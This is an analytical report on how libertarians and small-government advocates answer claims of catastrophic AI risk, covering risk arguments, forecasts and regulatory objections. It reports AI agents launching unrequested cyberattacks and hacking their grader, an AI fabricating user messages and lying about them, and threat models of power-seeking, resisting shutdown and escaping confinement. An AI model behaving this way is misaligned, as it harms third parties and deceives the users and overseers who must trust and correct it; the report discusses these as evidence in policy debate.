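# Libertarian and small-government responses to claims of catastrophic AI risk

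## The risk claim and the political tradition that answers it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes deaths, or a loss of human control, on a vast scale. Extinction is the extreme case. Some AI researchers, including employees of the companies that build the most advanced systems, think this risk is high enough for governments to act on, and many of them want governments to slow the technology down or ban parts of it. Much of the organised opposition to such measures comes from advocates of small government. These include libertarians, who believe either that nobody, including the state, may use force except to protect people and property, or that state action beyond such protection usually does harm. They also include classical liberals, who favour free markets and limited government but accept the state as necessary, and free-market conservatives. Their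 responses range from denying that there is any danger to proposing a narrow role for government.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has warned of the danger for about two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) presents a compact version of the argument as a chain of separate claims.

The argument for catastrophic risk begins with the claim that machines do not stop improving when they reach human level. In the board game Go, AI went within about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing a match to the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training without seeing any human games. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. AI can also help design better AI, so each gain makes the next one easier. The end point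 is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task.

The next claim is that such a system would pursue goals, meaning that it would pick actions that bring about some outcome and find another route when something blocks the first one. This does not require feelings or consciousness. Companies have a commercial reason to build systems like this, because customers will pay for a machine that can finish a long job.

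The next problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing a goal into it line by line. A system that has learned to do what people want and one that has learned to do whatever scores well can behave identically during training but differently in new situations. MIRI considers it very likely that a superintelligence would end up with the wrong goals.

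The last step in the argument is that money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal would tend to acquire them and to resist being switched off. It would then harm people because they were in its way, without any malice. MIRI concludes that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would probably end in human extinction. Others who take the argument seriously give lower numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, once gave governments a figure of 10% over twenty years, but by April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. Shifts this large are one reason so many people doubt the probability estimates.

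An incident in 2026 gave the argument a small real example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Amodei, who is chief executive of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident is decent evidence for the claim about wrong goals but much weaker evidence for the claim about means, where Amodei has to extrapolate.

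Losing control of an AI system differs from misuse, and Amodei lists the two separately. In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, as when a terrorist uses it to help make a biological weapon. Small-government thought has long answered such harm by finding the person and punishing the crime. When developers lose control of a system, there may be no criminal to punish, because the harm can happen even though the developer and the customers meant well.

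### What each strand objects to in regulation

Some libertarians argue from rights. They start with self-ownership, the idea that each person has the kind of control over his or her own body that an owner has over property. Robert Nozick, the philosopher whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) made academics take the view seriously, concluded that only a minimal state is legitimate. Such a state may provide only police, courts and a military, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*. Libertarians dispute even that much. Anarcho-capitalists would leave protection to private firms, and Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's case for the minimal state fails at every step. A rights-based libertarian objects to an AI licensing law because it threatens force against an engineer who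 has not harmed anyone.

Other libertarians defend markets by their consequences, arguing that markets leave people better off than the realistic alternatives do. This tradition includes David Hume, Adam Smith, John Stuart Mill and modern economists such as Milton Friedman. These libertarians also argue that regulation tends to backfire, often citing drug prohibition, which creates a black market with high prices, poor quality control and violence. The parallel worry about AI is that strict rules would delay cures and growth while pushing development towards less careful places. Because this case is empirical, evidence of a large enough danger could in principle overturn it, which is not so obviously true of the argument from rights.

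Public choice is the branch of economics that treats officials and voters as people who respond to their own incentives. Politicians want re-election and bureaucrats want bigger budgets. A wasteful policy can pass, and then be very hard to repeal, when it benefits a few people and spreads its costs thinly over everyone. One result is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. The Mises Institute's *Libertarianism and Public Choice* discusses the views of Michael Munger, a political scientist at Duke University, who thinks public choice is a more persuasive defence of free markets than natural rights. Most people, he argues, reject the premises of the rights argument, and the discussion ends there. In the AI debate, the public choice objection is that large companies may welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

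The economist Friedrich Hayek made a different objection, that no central authority could collect the knowledge it needs in time to use it. What people know about their own circumstances, needs and skills is scattered among millions of them and changes constantly. Prices convey much of this knowledge. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without needing to know why. A Hayekian therefore asks how an AI safety agency's staff could know which designs are dangerous, or what society would forgo by banning them, when the technology changes every few months.

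The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* notes that many people call Hayek a classical liberal. Classical liberals share most of these suspicions but accept a larger role for the state, including providing some public goods, such as defence, which protects everybody whether or not they pay. They object much less to a general rule against endangering others than to an agency with wide discretion over who may build what.

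Accelerationism is newer and has different roots. It spread among engineers and investors on social media from about 2022, often under the label e/acc, short for "effective accelerationism". Its followers want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose nearly all restraint on it. They often side with libertarians against a particular bill. Unlike libertarians, they also object when a company chooses to slow down with its own money, because they oppose the delay itself.

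### Why the claim is awkward for all of them

If the risk claim is true, advanced AI carries an enormous externality, a harm imposed on people who did not agree to bear it, because the developer collects the profit while everyone alive shares the danger. No strand of libertarianism has ever approved of that. John Locke's law of nature, from which much of the rights tradition descends, forbids harming another person's life, liberty or possessions. The Stanford entry includes among a self-owner's rights compensation for trespass and the right to restrain someone who is about to trespass. Critics have complained that strict self-ownership would forbid letting even a few particles of pollution drift onto a stranger. Defenders reply that a sensible theory gives people some "elbow room" for trivial intrusions. But a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is hard to call trivial,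 since it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

The theory of rights also has no agreed way to decide how much risk is too much. Driving to work might kill a pedestrian, but nobody thinks it should be illegal. McKerlie's *Rights and Risk* (1986) concludes that a view built on rights cannot draw this line satisfactorily because of the basic nature of the view. Nozick proposed that people may forbid an activity that only might harm them, provided that they compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. Applied to AI, this would allow a ban at public expense. Nozick also did not want to rule out overriding rights to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror", as an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* points out. Libertarians who refuse any such exception face an objection that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Hume: absolute self-ownership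 would seem to forbid scratching one person's finger to save the whole world. Philosophers meant this example to be far-fetched, but the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe makes it much less so.

The tragedy of the commons, a favourite parable of consequence-based libertarians, poses a problem for their response to AI risk. In the parable, herders share a pasture. If two herders both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both overgraze, each gets 1. If only one overgrazes, that herder gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each herder does better by overgrazing whatever the other does, so both overgraze and end up with 1. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies described a similar situation, with intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The comparison is imperfect because a catastrophe would also kill the winners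 of the race, which gives them some reason for care that the herders lack. More importantly, libertarians solve the herders' problem by dividing the pasture into private plots, so that each owner bears the damage from overgrazing, but the risk of extinction cannot be divided this way.

Small-government advocates generally prefer to let people act and make them pay for the harm they do, instead of requiring permission first. The courts would not be much help here either, because liability requires a living plaintiff and a defendant with enough money. After an extinction there would be neither, and a company that had killed a million people would be judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages. Hayek's argument has a related difficulty. Markets work by trial and error, and entrepreneurs can turn failures into opportunities only if people survive them. Prices do not obviously solve the problem,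 since there is no market price from which a developer could learn what the survival of strangers is worth.

The usual remedy also requires extensive state power. Amodei's plan would place outside evaluators inside each AI company, and governments would require the other leading companies to match Anthropic's commitment. Companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of progress, and some of these limits would need government support because of legal obstacles. Democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Someone trained in public choice will see this as leading firms asking the state for permission to restrain competition. Small-government advocates therefore have a motive to doubt the risk claim, though that does not make their doubts wrong.

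### September 2026

Specialists had argued about catastrophic AI risk for years before the debate reached a wide audience on 8 September 2026. That day Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report published in Fortune as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products look powerful, but Coxon said that this was no "marketing stunt".

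Evan Hubinger replied to the resignation by writing that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies him as Anthropic's alignment science lead. Liz Wolfe quoted the rest of his reply in Reason, the libertarian magazine. Hubinger personally put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. The number is one researcher's judgement, but he works on this problem for a living, and his employer had little to gain from his saying so publicly.

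Within days, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei published his call for a slowdown that weekend, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI quickly backed it. The venture capitalist David Sacks answered that the companies should stop pretending they needed anyone's permission, or a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He thought they already had good reason to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge product-liability claims. The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the warnings a "HOAX", while the Republican governors of Florida and Utah kept pushing for rules of their own.

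Small-government think tanks also responded. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that the economist Murray Rothbard helped to found, published Huddleston (2026), *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, on 14 September, and Schlott (2026), *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, two weeks later. At the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative, free-market think tank, Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, urged AI leaders to look for solutions themselves before handing the problem to politicians.

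Several other names recur in the debate. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues for free markets and limited but effective government. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, also in Washington, has campaigned against federal regulation since the 1980s. Since 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has disputed the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, accepts a limited role for the state.

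In this report, denial is the claim that there is no serious chance of catastrophe, and downplaying is the claim that the chance is too small, too distant or too vague to act on. Neither word implies that the speaker is wrong or insincere. The title of Huddleston's article strictly rules out only an imminent end of the world, though it sounds like denial. The article's summary is about balancing risks against progress, which is closer to downplaying. Howell's advice is neither, since a person can think the danger is serious and still want to keep politicians away from it.

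## The view that catastrophe is too unlikely or unproven to act on

Most of the small-government writers who answered the warnings of September 2026 argued that nobody had shown the danger to be likely enough, or clear enough, to justify a law. Few tried to prove that AI is safe, which is a harder position to defend because it requires knowing how AI will turn out.

Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute gave the optimistic version of this view six days after Coxon resigned, writing that "we've found better solutions to the concerns", ones that balance the risks without "shutting down innovation". On the same day, four editors of Reason, Peter Suderman, Katherine Mangu-Ward, Nick Gillespie and Matt Welch, spent the first twenty minutes of their podcast discussing whether anyone should take the companies' warnings seriously. They also questioned whether regulation would reduce any genuine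 risk or just protect today's dominant firms from competition.

Steven Greenhut's column in Reason on 25 September has a headline advising readers not to build a bunker yet, but Greenhut is more uneasy than that suggests. He found a chatbot's flattery "downright creepy", and when he corrected its account of a book, it stuck to its version even after he said he was the author. He still expects new AI laws to do little except generate lawsuits and protect big companies from start-ups. He argues that legislators who struggle to modernise the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles cannot control systems that even their creators don't understand. He may be right about the legislators, but the creators' lack of understanding is also one of the main reasons to think the systems are dangerous.

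Human Progress, a Cato project that documents improvements in living standards, made a more philosophical case in *The AI Debate*. The essay grants that AI could cause mass death but treats this as a risk that comes with all new knowledge. It argues that nobody can fully predict what a discovery will lead to before making it, so every line of research carries some chance of disaster.

In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* (2023), the economist James Broughel argued that AI rules should go through the same steps that American regulators are meant to follow for any rule, beginning with "Demonstrate a problem exists". He thought the likelihood of a "Terminator scenario" was unclear, but accepted that governments should give it priority once somebody shows that the danger is large enough.

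### The missing mechanism

Critics often complain that people who predict catastrophe never explain how it would happen. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) says the resignation letters and alarming posts lack "specificity". Greenhut also finds it unclear how AI would cause doomsday, but when he asked an AI agent, it suggested lethal pathogens and attacks on infrastructure. So there are proposed mechanisms, and the fair complaint is that nobody has described one in enough detail for a sceptic to check it.

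People who believe in the risk usually reply with an analogy to chess. An amateur playing a world champion can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will do it. This answers the argument that catastrophe is unlikely because nobody can say how it would happen. It does less to show that catastrophe is likely, because the amateur's confidence rests on thousands of past games in which champions beat amateurs, and there is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence.

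The lack of a mechanism is a bigger problem for policy. Broughel compares a careless regulator to someone who keeps mopping a wet floor and never looks at the leaky roof. Governments should perhaps watch the firms that synthesise DNA if the likeliest catastrophe is an engineered virus, but data centres if it is a swarm of agents spreading through the internet. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, has a similar worry. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) discusses a newspaper scenario in which rogue AIs hack their way out of confinement and design a supervirus. He thinks the hacking is plausible and already happening, but he complains that science-fiction scenarios give people something to fear without pointing to any realistic change in policy.

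### Objections from what AI cannot do

Some doubts about catastrophe rest on the limits of the technology, and events in 2026 have weakened several of them. In February the libertarian activist Paul Jacob (2026) relayed an argument from Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, that today's systems are "fundamentally about prediction", meaning that they predict the next element in a sequence. Jacob hoped this was reassuring but suspected that somebody would soon connect the predictor to "some sort of truly active mechanism".

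Companies were already doing so. In *The AI Future*, a Cato commentary from the same month that rejects both doom and euphoria, Frazier (2026) mentions models that can carry out tasks lasting hours. Seven months later, Amodei described OpenAI's agents launching cyberattacks that nobody had requested. Greenhut himself cites a British group, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which counted 1,664 incidents of lost control in 2026. In one, an AI inserted fake user messages into a conversation to simulate consent, then told the user they had written them.

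This count isn't adjusted for how much agents are used, so it will probably rise as more people use them. Most of the incidents also fall far short of mass death. But they show that a system trained to predict text can take harmful actions on its own initiative.

Chilson's other objection has held up better. He argued that believers had turned the alignment problem into "a tautology about how all intelligent systems must behave". If a theorist defines intelligence so that every intelligent system seeks power, no experiment could count against the theory. The incidents allow a more modest claim than the one Chilson attacked, that some systems seek power under some conditions. Researchers can now test that claim by measuring how often agents misbehave, and under what training.

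The computer scientist Cal Newport denies that AI companies can build a superintelligence. "We have no idea how to create such machines," he wrote in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the day after the Anthropic employees spoke out. His claim is hard to fault today, since nobody has built one, but it is weaker as a forecast than the same claim about a bridge or a rocket would be. Engineers train AI systems without a theory of how the result works, and have repeatedly obtained abilities that they did not know how to design.

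Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are not libertarians, make a subtler objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing methods from building applications and from businesses adopting those applications, which happens slowly. Events have not refuted this. Slow adoption limits the harm that AI can do through the institutions that use it, but it offers less protection against an agent that escapes from a laboratory, since the agent would not need a business to adopt it.

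Another objection is physical. A reader of Human Progress's newsletter argued that AI needs electricity and people to maintain its hardware, so destroying humanity would be suicidal. AI still depends on people in 2026, which gives a goal-directed AI a strong reason to keep them alive until robots can run the power stations. That makes extinction much less likely in the next few years than by the end of the century. The argument does not apply to an AI that miscalculates, or to a terrorist who uses AI to make a virus.

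Much of the argument in September failed to distinguish between these dates. The headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, gave the public a deadline of about four years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for years and does not object to regulating them, attacked that deadline in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), while insisting that AI poses many real risks. Agreeing with him about 2030 gives a reader no information about the risk by 2060.

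### Where the numbers come from

Greenhut says of Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, "I'm not sure how he calculated those odds". The doubt is reasonable, because insurers can derive the chance of a house fire from millions of houses, but there is only one humanity from which to estimate the chance of catastrophe.

One way to estimate the risk is to split the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave a 65% chance that people could build AI capable of strategic planning by 2070, 80% that they would have strong incentives to do so, and 40% that aligned systems would be much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones. He then gave a 65% chance that some misaligned systems would seek power in very damaging ways,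 40% that this would end in the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, and 95% that this would be an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The method makes disagreement easier to locate but still relies on guesswork. If a sceptic halves each of the first five numbers, the answer falls by a factor of 32, to 0.16%, even though none of the changes looks extreme. Two sensible people can therefore reach answers that differ thirtyfold without either making an obvious mistake.

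Another method is to ask people with a good forecasting record. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well at predicting world events in earlier contests, and 80 were specialists in various dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams over several months, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning, but the two groups' forecasts hardly converged. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

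The institute reported a smaller, more intensive follow-up exercise in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It paired eleven people who were worried about AI with eleven who were not. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20% and the sceptics' about 0.1%. When the organisers asked about very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at about 40% and 30%. The sceptics thought powerful AI could do harm, but they apparently expected it to arrive slowly enough for people to adapt.

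In surveys, AI researchers have given higher estimates than the superforecasters did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The median rose to 10% when the question mentioned people's inability to control advanced AI. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about AI risk may have been more likely to reply.

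The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of extinction risk. In a side experiment to the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked university graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median answer was 5%. When they asked a similar group for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events for comparison, the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. Most people clearly have no stable estimate of the risk, which matters to anyone citing a public poll as evidence about extinction.

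By 2025 the institute could check the tournament's short-range forecasts, which showed that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than AI specialists. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. On a set of AI benchmarks, superforecasters had on average given about 9% to the results that occurred, and specialists about 25%. This is a reason to distrust the 0.38% estimate so far as it depended on slow progress. However, the institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-range questions and belief in long-range danger, and fast progress in mathematics does not show that an AI would be disposed to kill people.

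Some sceptics appeal to history rather than surveys. A commenter on the site of the political writer Hanania pointed out that no technology has ever killed everyone or come close. Another commenter called this survivorship bias, since nobody would be left to record the exception. That is true of extinction, but survivors could have recorded a technology that killed a third of humanity, and they have not. This history is some evidence for a low starting estimate of the risk from a new technology in general. How far to adjust that estimate for AI depends on whether AI shares earlier technologies' inability to make plans.

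The estimates are poor evidence for any particular probability of catastrophe, but they are better evidence against certainty either way. The people with the best forecasting records and the people who know the most about AI both consider the danger more than negligible, and each group's median estimate is well below 50%.

### Pascal's mugging

Suppose a stranger with no weapon asks for a man's wallet and promises to repay him tomorrow with magic. When the man refuses, the stranger raises the promised reward until the expected gain is worth more than what is in the wallet, however small the chance that he is honest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of banning superintelligence, called this "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it into a short dialogue. Nearly everyone agrees that the man should keep his wallet, though philosophers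 disagree about why.

Sceptics see the same trick in the case for AI regulation, with extinction in place of the magical reward. This criticism is fair to some versions of the case. Bostrom has estimated that Earth alone could support 10 million billion future lives. On that figure, a policy that cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save ten million lives in expectation. A law that did almost nothing would seem well worth passing, and so would its opposite, if somebody could imagine a one-in-a-billion chance that it helped. Because this reasoning can support any policy, it doesn't help in choosing one.

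Leaving out future people removes the trick, because the loss is then at most about eight billion lives. The question is then how large the probability is. Societies already have ways of dealing with small chances of death. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in its written guidance, regards a yearly risk of death below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, and 1 in 10,000 as the most that anyone should normally impose on members of the public. The table spreads the estimates evenly over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100 and compares them with those two levels.

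| Estimate or standard | Chance by 2100 | Expected deaths | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 0.008% | 600,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Sceptics in the 2024 exercise | about 0.1% | 8 million | 1 in 78,000 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 30 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| British limit for the public | 0.78% | 62 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% | 240 million | 1 in 2,600 |

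By this standard, the risk is too high to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging once it reaches about 1 in 13,000 by 2100. The superforecasters' estimate is about fifty times higher, and even the sceptics' is more than ten times higher. Hubinger's estimate works out at 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times the British limit. Anyone who calls the danger negligible must either be far more confident of safety than nearly everyone who has studied the question, or trust the graduates who answered 1 in 15 million. A libertarian may reject the British regulator's threshold, but would then have to name and defend another.

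In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the economist Jeffrey Miron quotes Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction within thirty years, appeals to the record of failed predictions, and concludes that "we would bet against it". Hinton's own estimate would support the same bet. Miron overlooks that an unlikely disaster can still justify precautions, which is why people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

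The sceptics' better reply is that a policy to slow AI may not reduce the risk enough to justify the deaths caused by delay. About 60 million people die each year. If a year's earlier access to advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a one-year pause would result in 600,000 more deaths. That equals the expected loss from a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction, so the pause would be worthwhile only if it cut the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 13,000. If the risk starts at 0.38%, the pause would have to remove about 2% of it. If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, the pause would have to remove about 20%, which is a large reduction for one year. Greenhut's claim that slowing AI would accomplish nothing useful implies that the actual reduction would be close to zero. If he is right about that, his case succeeds even if Hubinger is right about the danger.

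Human Progress goes further and argues that stagnation is more likely to lead to extinction. Bostrom once compared invention to drawing balls from an urn in which one black ball destroys the civilisation that draws it. The physicist David Deutsch answers that each white ball "reduces the number of black balls in the jar", because knowledge also protects people, just as a way to deflect asteroids would have saved the dinosaurs. He is surely right about the long run, but asteroids of that size strike only about once in a hundred million years. The philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of extinction from natural causes at roughly 1 in 10,000 a century, so a ten-year delay would add about 1 in 100,000. The essay also says that an AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity would be a "panacea" against other threats. That would be true only if the AI did what people want, and whether it would is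 the point in dispute.

### Radical uncertainty

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen, a widely read sceptic with libertarian sympathies, argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, for "radical agnosticism" about where AI will lead, rather than for a low probability of catastrophe. He reasoned that nobody who saw the first printing presses could have foreseen what they would do to religion and government, and that AI is a change of the same order, so any particular future that somebody describes, including extinction, is unlikely. Cowen also denied that people could choose to keep things as they were. In his view, the unusually stable decades after the Second World War were ending anyway, and a country that held back on AI would face a future just as unpredictable, perhaps with China in the lead.

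Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied within days in *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). He described the fallacy as reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a huge alien starship approaching Earth, he argued, nobody would know what it would do, but it would be odd to conclude that there was no need to worry.

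Alexander is right on the narrow point that ignorance lowers confidence in a good outcome as well as in a bad one. Someone who truly has no idea what AI will do cannot put the chance of disaster at 0.1%. Individually improbable scenarios can also add up to a substantial risk. A hundred separate routes to catastrophe, each with a chance of 0.1%, would together come to nearly 10%. Cowen can correctly answer that there are many more routes to survival, but this shows only that counting scenarios cannot establish how likely catastrophe is.

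Cowen's argument does hold against someone who is 95% sure of extinction, because that person has to be right about a long series of unprecedented events, and theories of that kind have a poor record. The starship analogy also doesn't refute his point that there is no safe option. Astronomers don't build the starship they observe, but governments considering an AI pause have to choose between two courses whose results they cannot foresee. Cowen does not show that the two are equally bad, however. A government can usually reverse a decision to delay a technology, whereas nobody can recall a superintelligence that has escaped control. This asymmetry is less obvious to libertarians, because they also doubt that governments give up emergency powers.

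### Who has to prove what

Most of these disputes stem from a disagreement about what government should do by default. Broughel wants evidence that a problem is substantial and "typically systemic, rather than merely anecdotal" before anyone regulates. This is sound practice for misleading chatbots or biased hiring software, because the harms recur and an agency can count them. But a one-time catastrophe would not form a recurring pattern, and there might be no agency left to regulate afterward. The evidence therefore has to come from lesser events, such as AI agents attacking computers without instructions, which Broughel's standard would treat as anecdotal.

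Libertarian principles do not settle who should bear the burden of proof, because a person who would use force against an engineer must justify doing so, and so must an engineer who may be endangering strangers.

A reader of Human Progress's newsletter offered a more workable rule while defending the sceptical side. He called it plausible that AI will disrupt society, extraordinary that it will kill everyone, and more extraordinary still that governments should bomb data centres to stop it. Yudkowsky has in fact written that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. On this view, harsher measures require stronger proof. It is sensible to demand near-certainty before an airstrike, but absurd to demand it before asking a company to report that its agents have broken into somebody's computers.

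Broughel seems to have seen the difficulty, since he wrote in 2023 that existential risks would probably need "special and potentially more aggressive solutions" than AI's everyday harms. Greenhut did not go that far three years later, even with 1,664 incidents to consider.

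## The view that government control is the greater danger

Some opponents of regulation accept that AI might kill billions of people. They argue that state control would make this catastrophe more likely or replace it with something about as bad, such as a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

The economist Robin Hanson set out much of the case in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, published in early September 2026. He observes that people usually deal with dangerous behaviour through lawsuits, or through threats of retaliation where no law applies, and that both work between parties of comparable power. Supporters of a pause, meaning a halt or limit on training more capable AI, fear that runaway AIs would become too powerful for either to work. Hanson accepts that a bad enough problem can justify an unreliable and damaging remedy, but he thinks a pause would be less reliable and more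 damaging than its supporters suggest.

### AI in a few licensed hands

Two weeks after Coxon's resignation, Matthew Petti argued in Reason that the AI safety movement was making AI less safe. He expects safety rules to leave AI in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly". In his view, governments would need "tyrannical means" to enforce a ban on uncontrolled research, and the public would lose both its knowledge of what AI can do and the tools to defend itself against misuse.

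Petti's main evidence is *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by researchers who worry about catastrophe. In the happy ending, the American government forces the AI companies to merge under presidential control, pushes China into accepting international control of advanced computers, and creates a world government run by a benevolent AI. Petti finds this dystopian too. *AI 2027* presents the ending as a forecast and does not endorse all the choices in it, so it is weak evidence of what safety advocates want, but better evidence of where people who have thought hard about controlling AI expect control to lead.

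In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn presents the economic version of this argument as a short story. A law bans training models above a certain size without a licence. This rules out every useful model that people can download and modify, so customers have to buy from the licensed companies, whose profits double. Three of these companies eventually make more than half of all US manufactured goods and dictate policy to the government. 1a3orn meant the story to illustrate a pattern and did not expect its details to come true, but it relies on the ordinary economic principle that limiting who may sell something raises its price.

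The best reply is that AI may concentrate power even without regulation. Training a leading model costs so much that only a handful of companies can do it, and if AI speeds up AI research, the leader could pull away from the rest. The realistic alternative to a few licensed companies may therefore be a few unlicensed ones, or a single company with a superintelligence. A licence can also require its holder to publish test results, which would partly answer Petti's complaint about secrecy. But licensing can also protect the leader by keeping out newcomers that might otherwise overtake it.

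### Paperwork as a barrier to entry

Regulation can also favour large firms without limiting their number. A form that takes a lawyer a month costs the same whether the company has ten employees or ten thousand. In another of 1a3orn's stories, a small laboratory asks permission to use many chips for a harmless experiment on how models work. The agency refuses, but approves requests from defence contractors, because it wrote its forms with them in mind.

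Opponents of regulation cite estimates of this burden as high as 1,140 hours of work per business for a single reporting rule. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the rule under President Biden to make companies with the most advanced models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, suspected that official estimates were too low. He asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours. Claude's answer was 1,140, Grok's was 380 and ChatGPT's was 280.

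The quoted figure is thus the highest of three guesses by chatbots, one of which was lower than the government's own estimate. Rinehart was open about the method and called his estimates "heroic". Others have been less careful; one opponent described dozens of such rules applying to tens of thousands of companies, although this one applied to fifteen at most. Even if Claude's estimate was right, the whole industry would have spent 17,100 hours, about a year's work for nine people. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, each company would have paid about $115,000, which is trivial for a firm that can afford to train a leading model.

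Broad rules can be expensive. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions in areas like hiring and lending could apply to 52,326 businesses, and Rinehart's preferred estimate of their ten-year cost is $31–49 billion. Small-government advocates therefore have good reason to prefer a rule aimed at a few developers of dangerous systems over a general AI law. Some legal scholars have suggested that expensive rules should take effect only once AI can do most of the paperwork.

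In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander defends AI companies against the charge of plotting to capture their regulators. He points out that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good answer to the charge of lying, but the public choice argument does not depend on anyone lying. The economist Bruce Yandle's standard example is a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists support out of conviction and bootleggers support because it brings them customers.

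### Regulators who aim at the wrong target

A safety agency might also make AI companies less safe by giving their safety staff the wrong work. 1a3orn imagines an engineer called Alice who suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. The agency is holding up the model's release because it has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos, and Alice's manager tells her to fix that problem or lose her job. Congress passed the relevant law before anyone had invented the technique that worries her.

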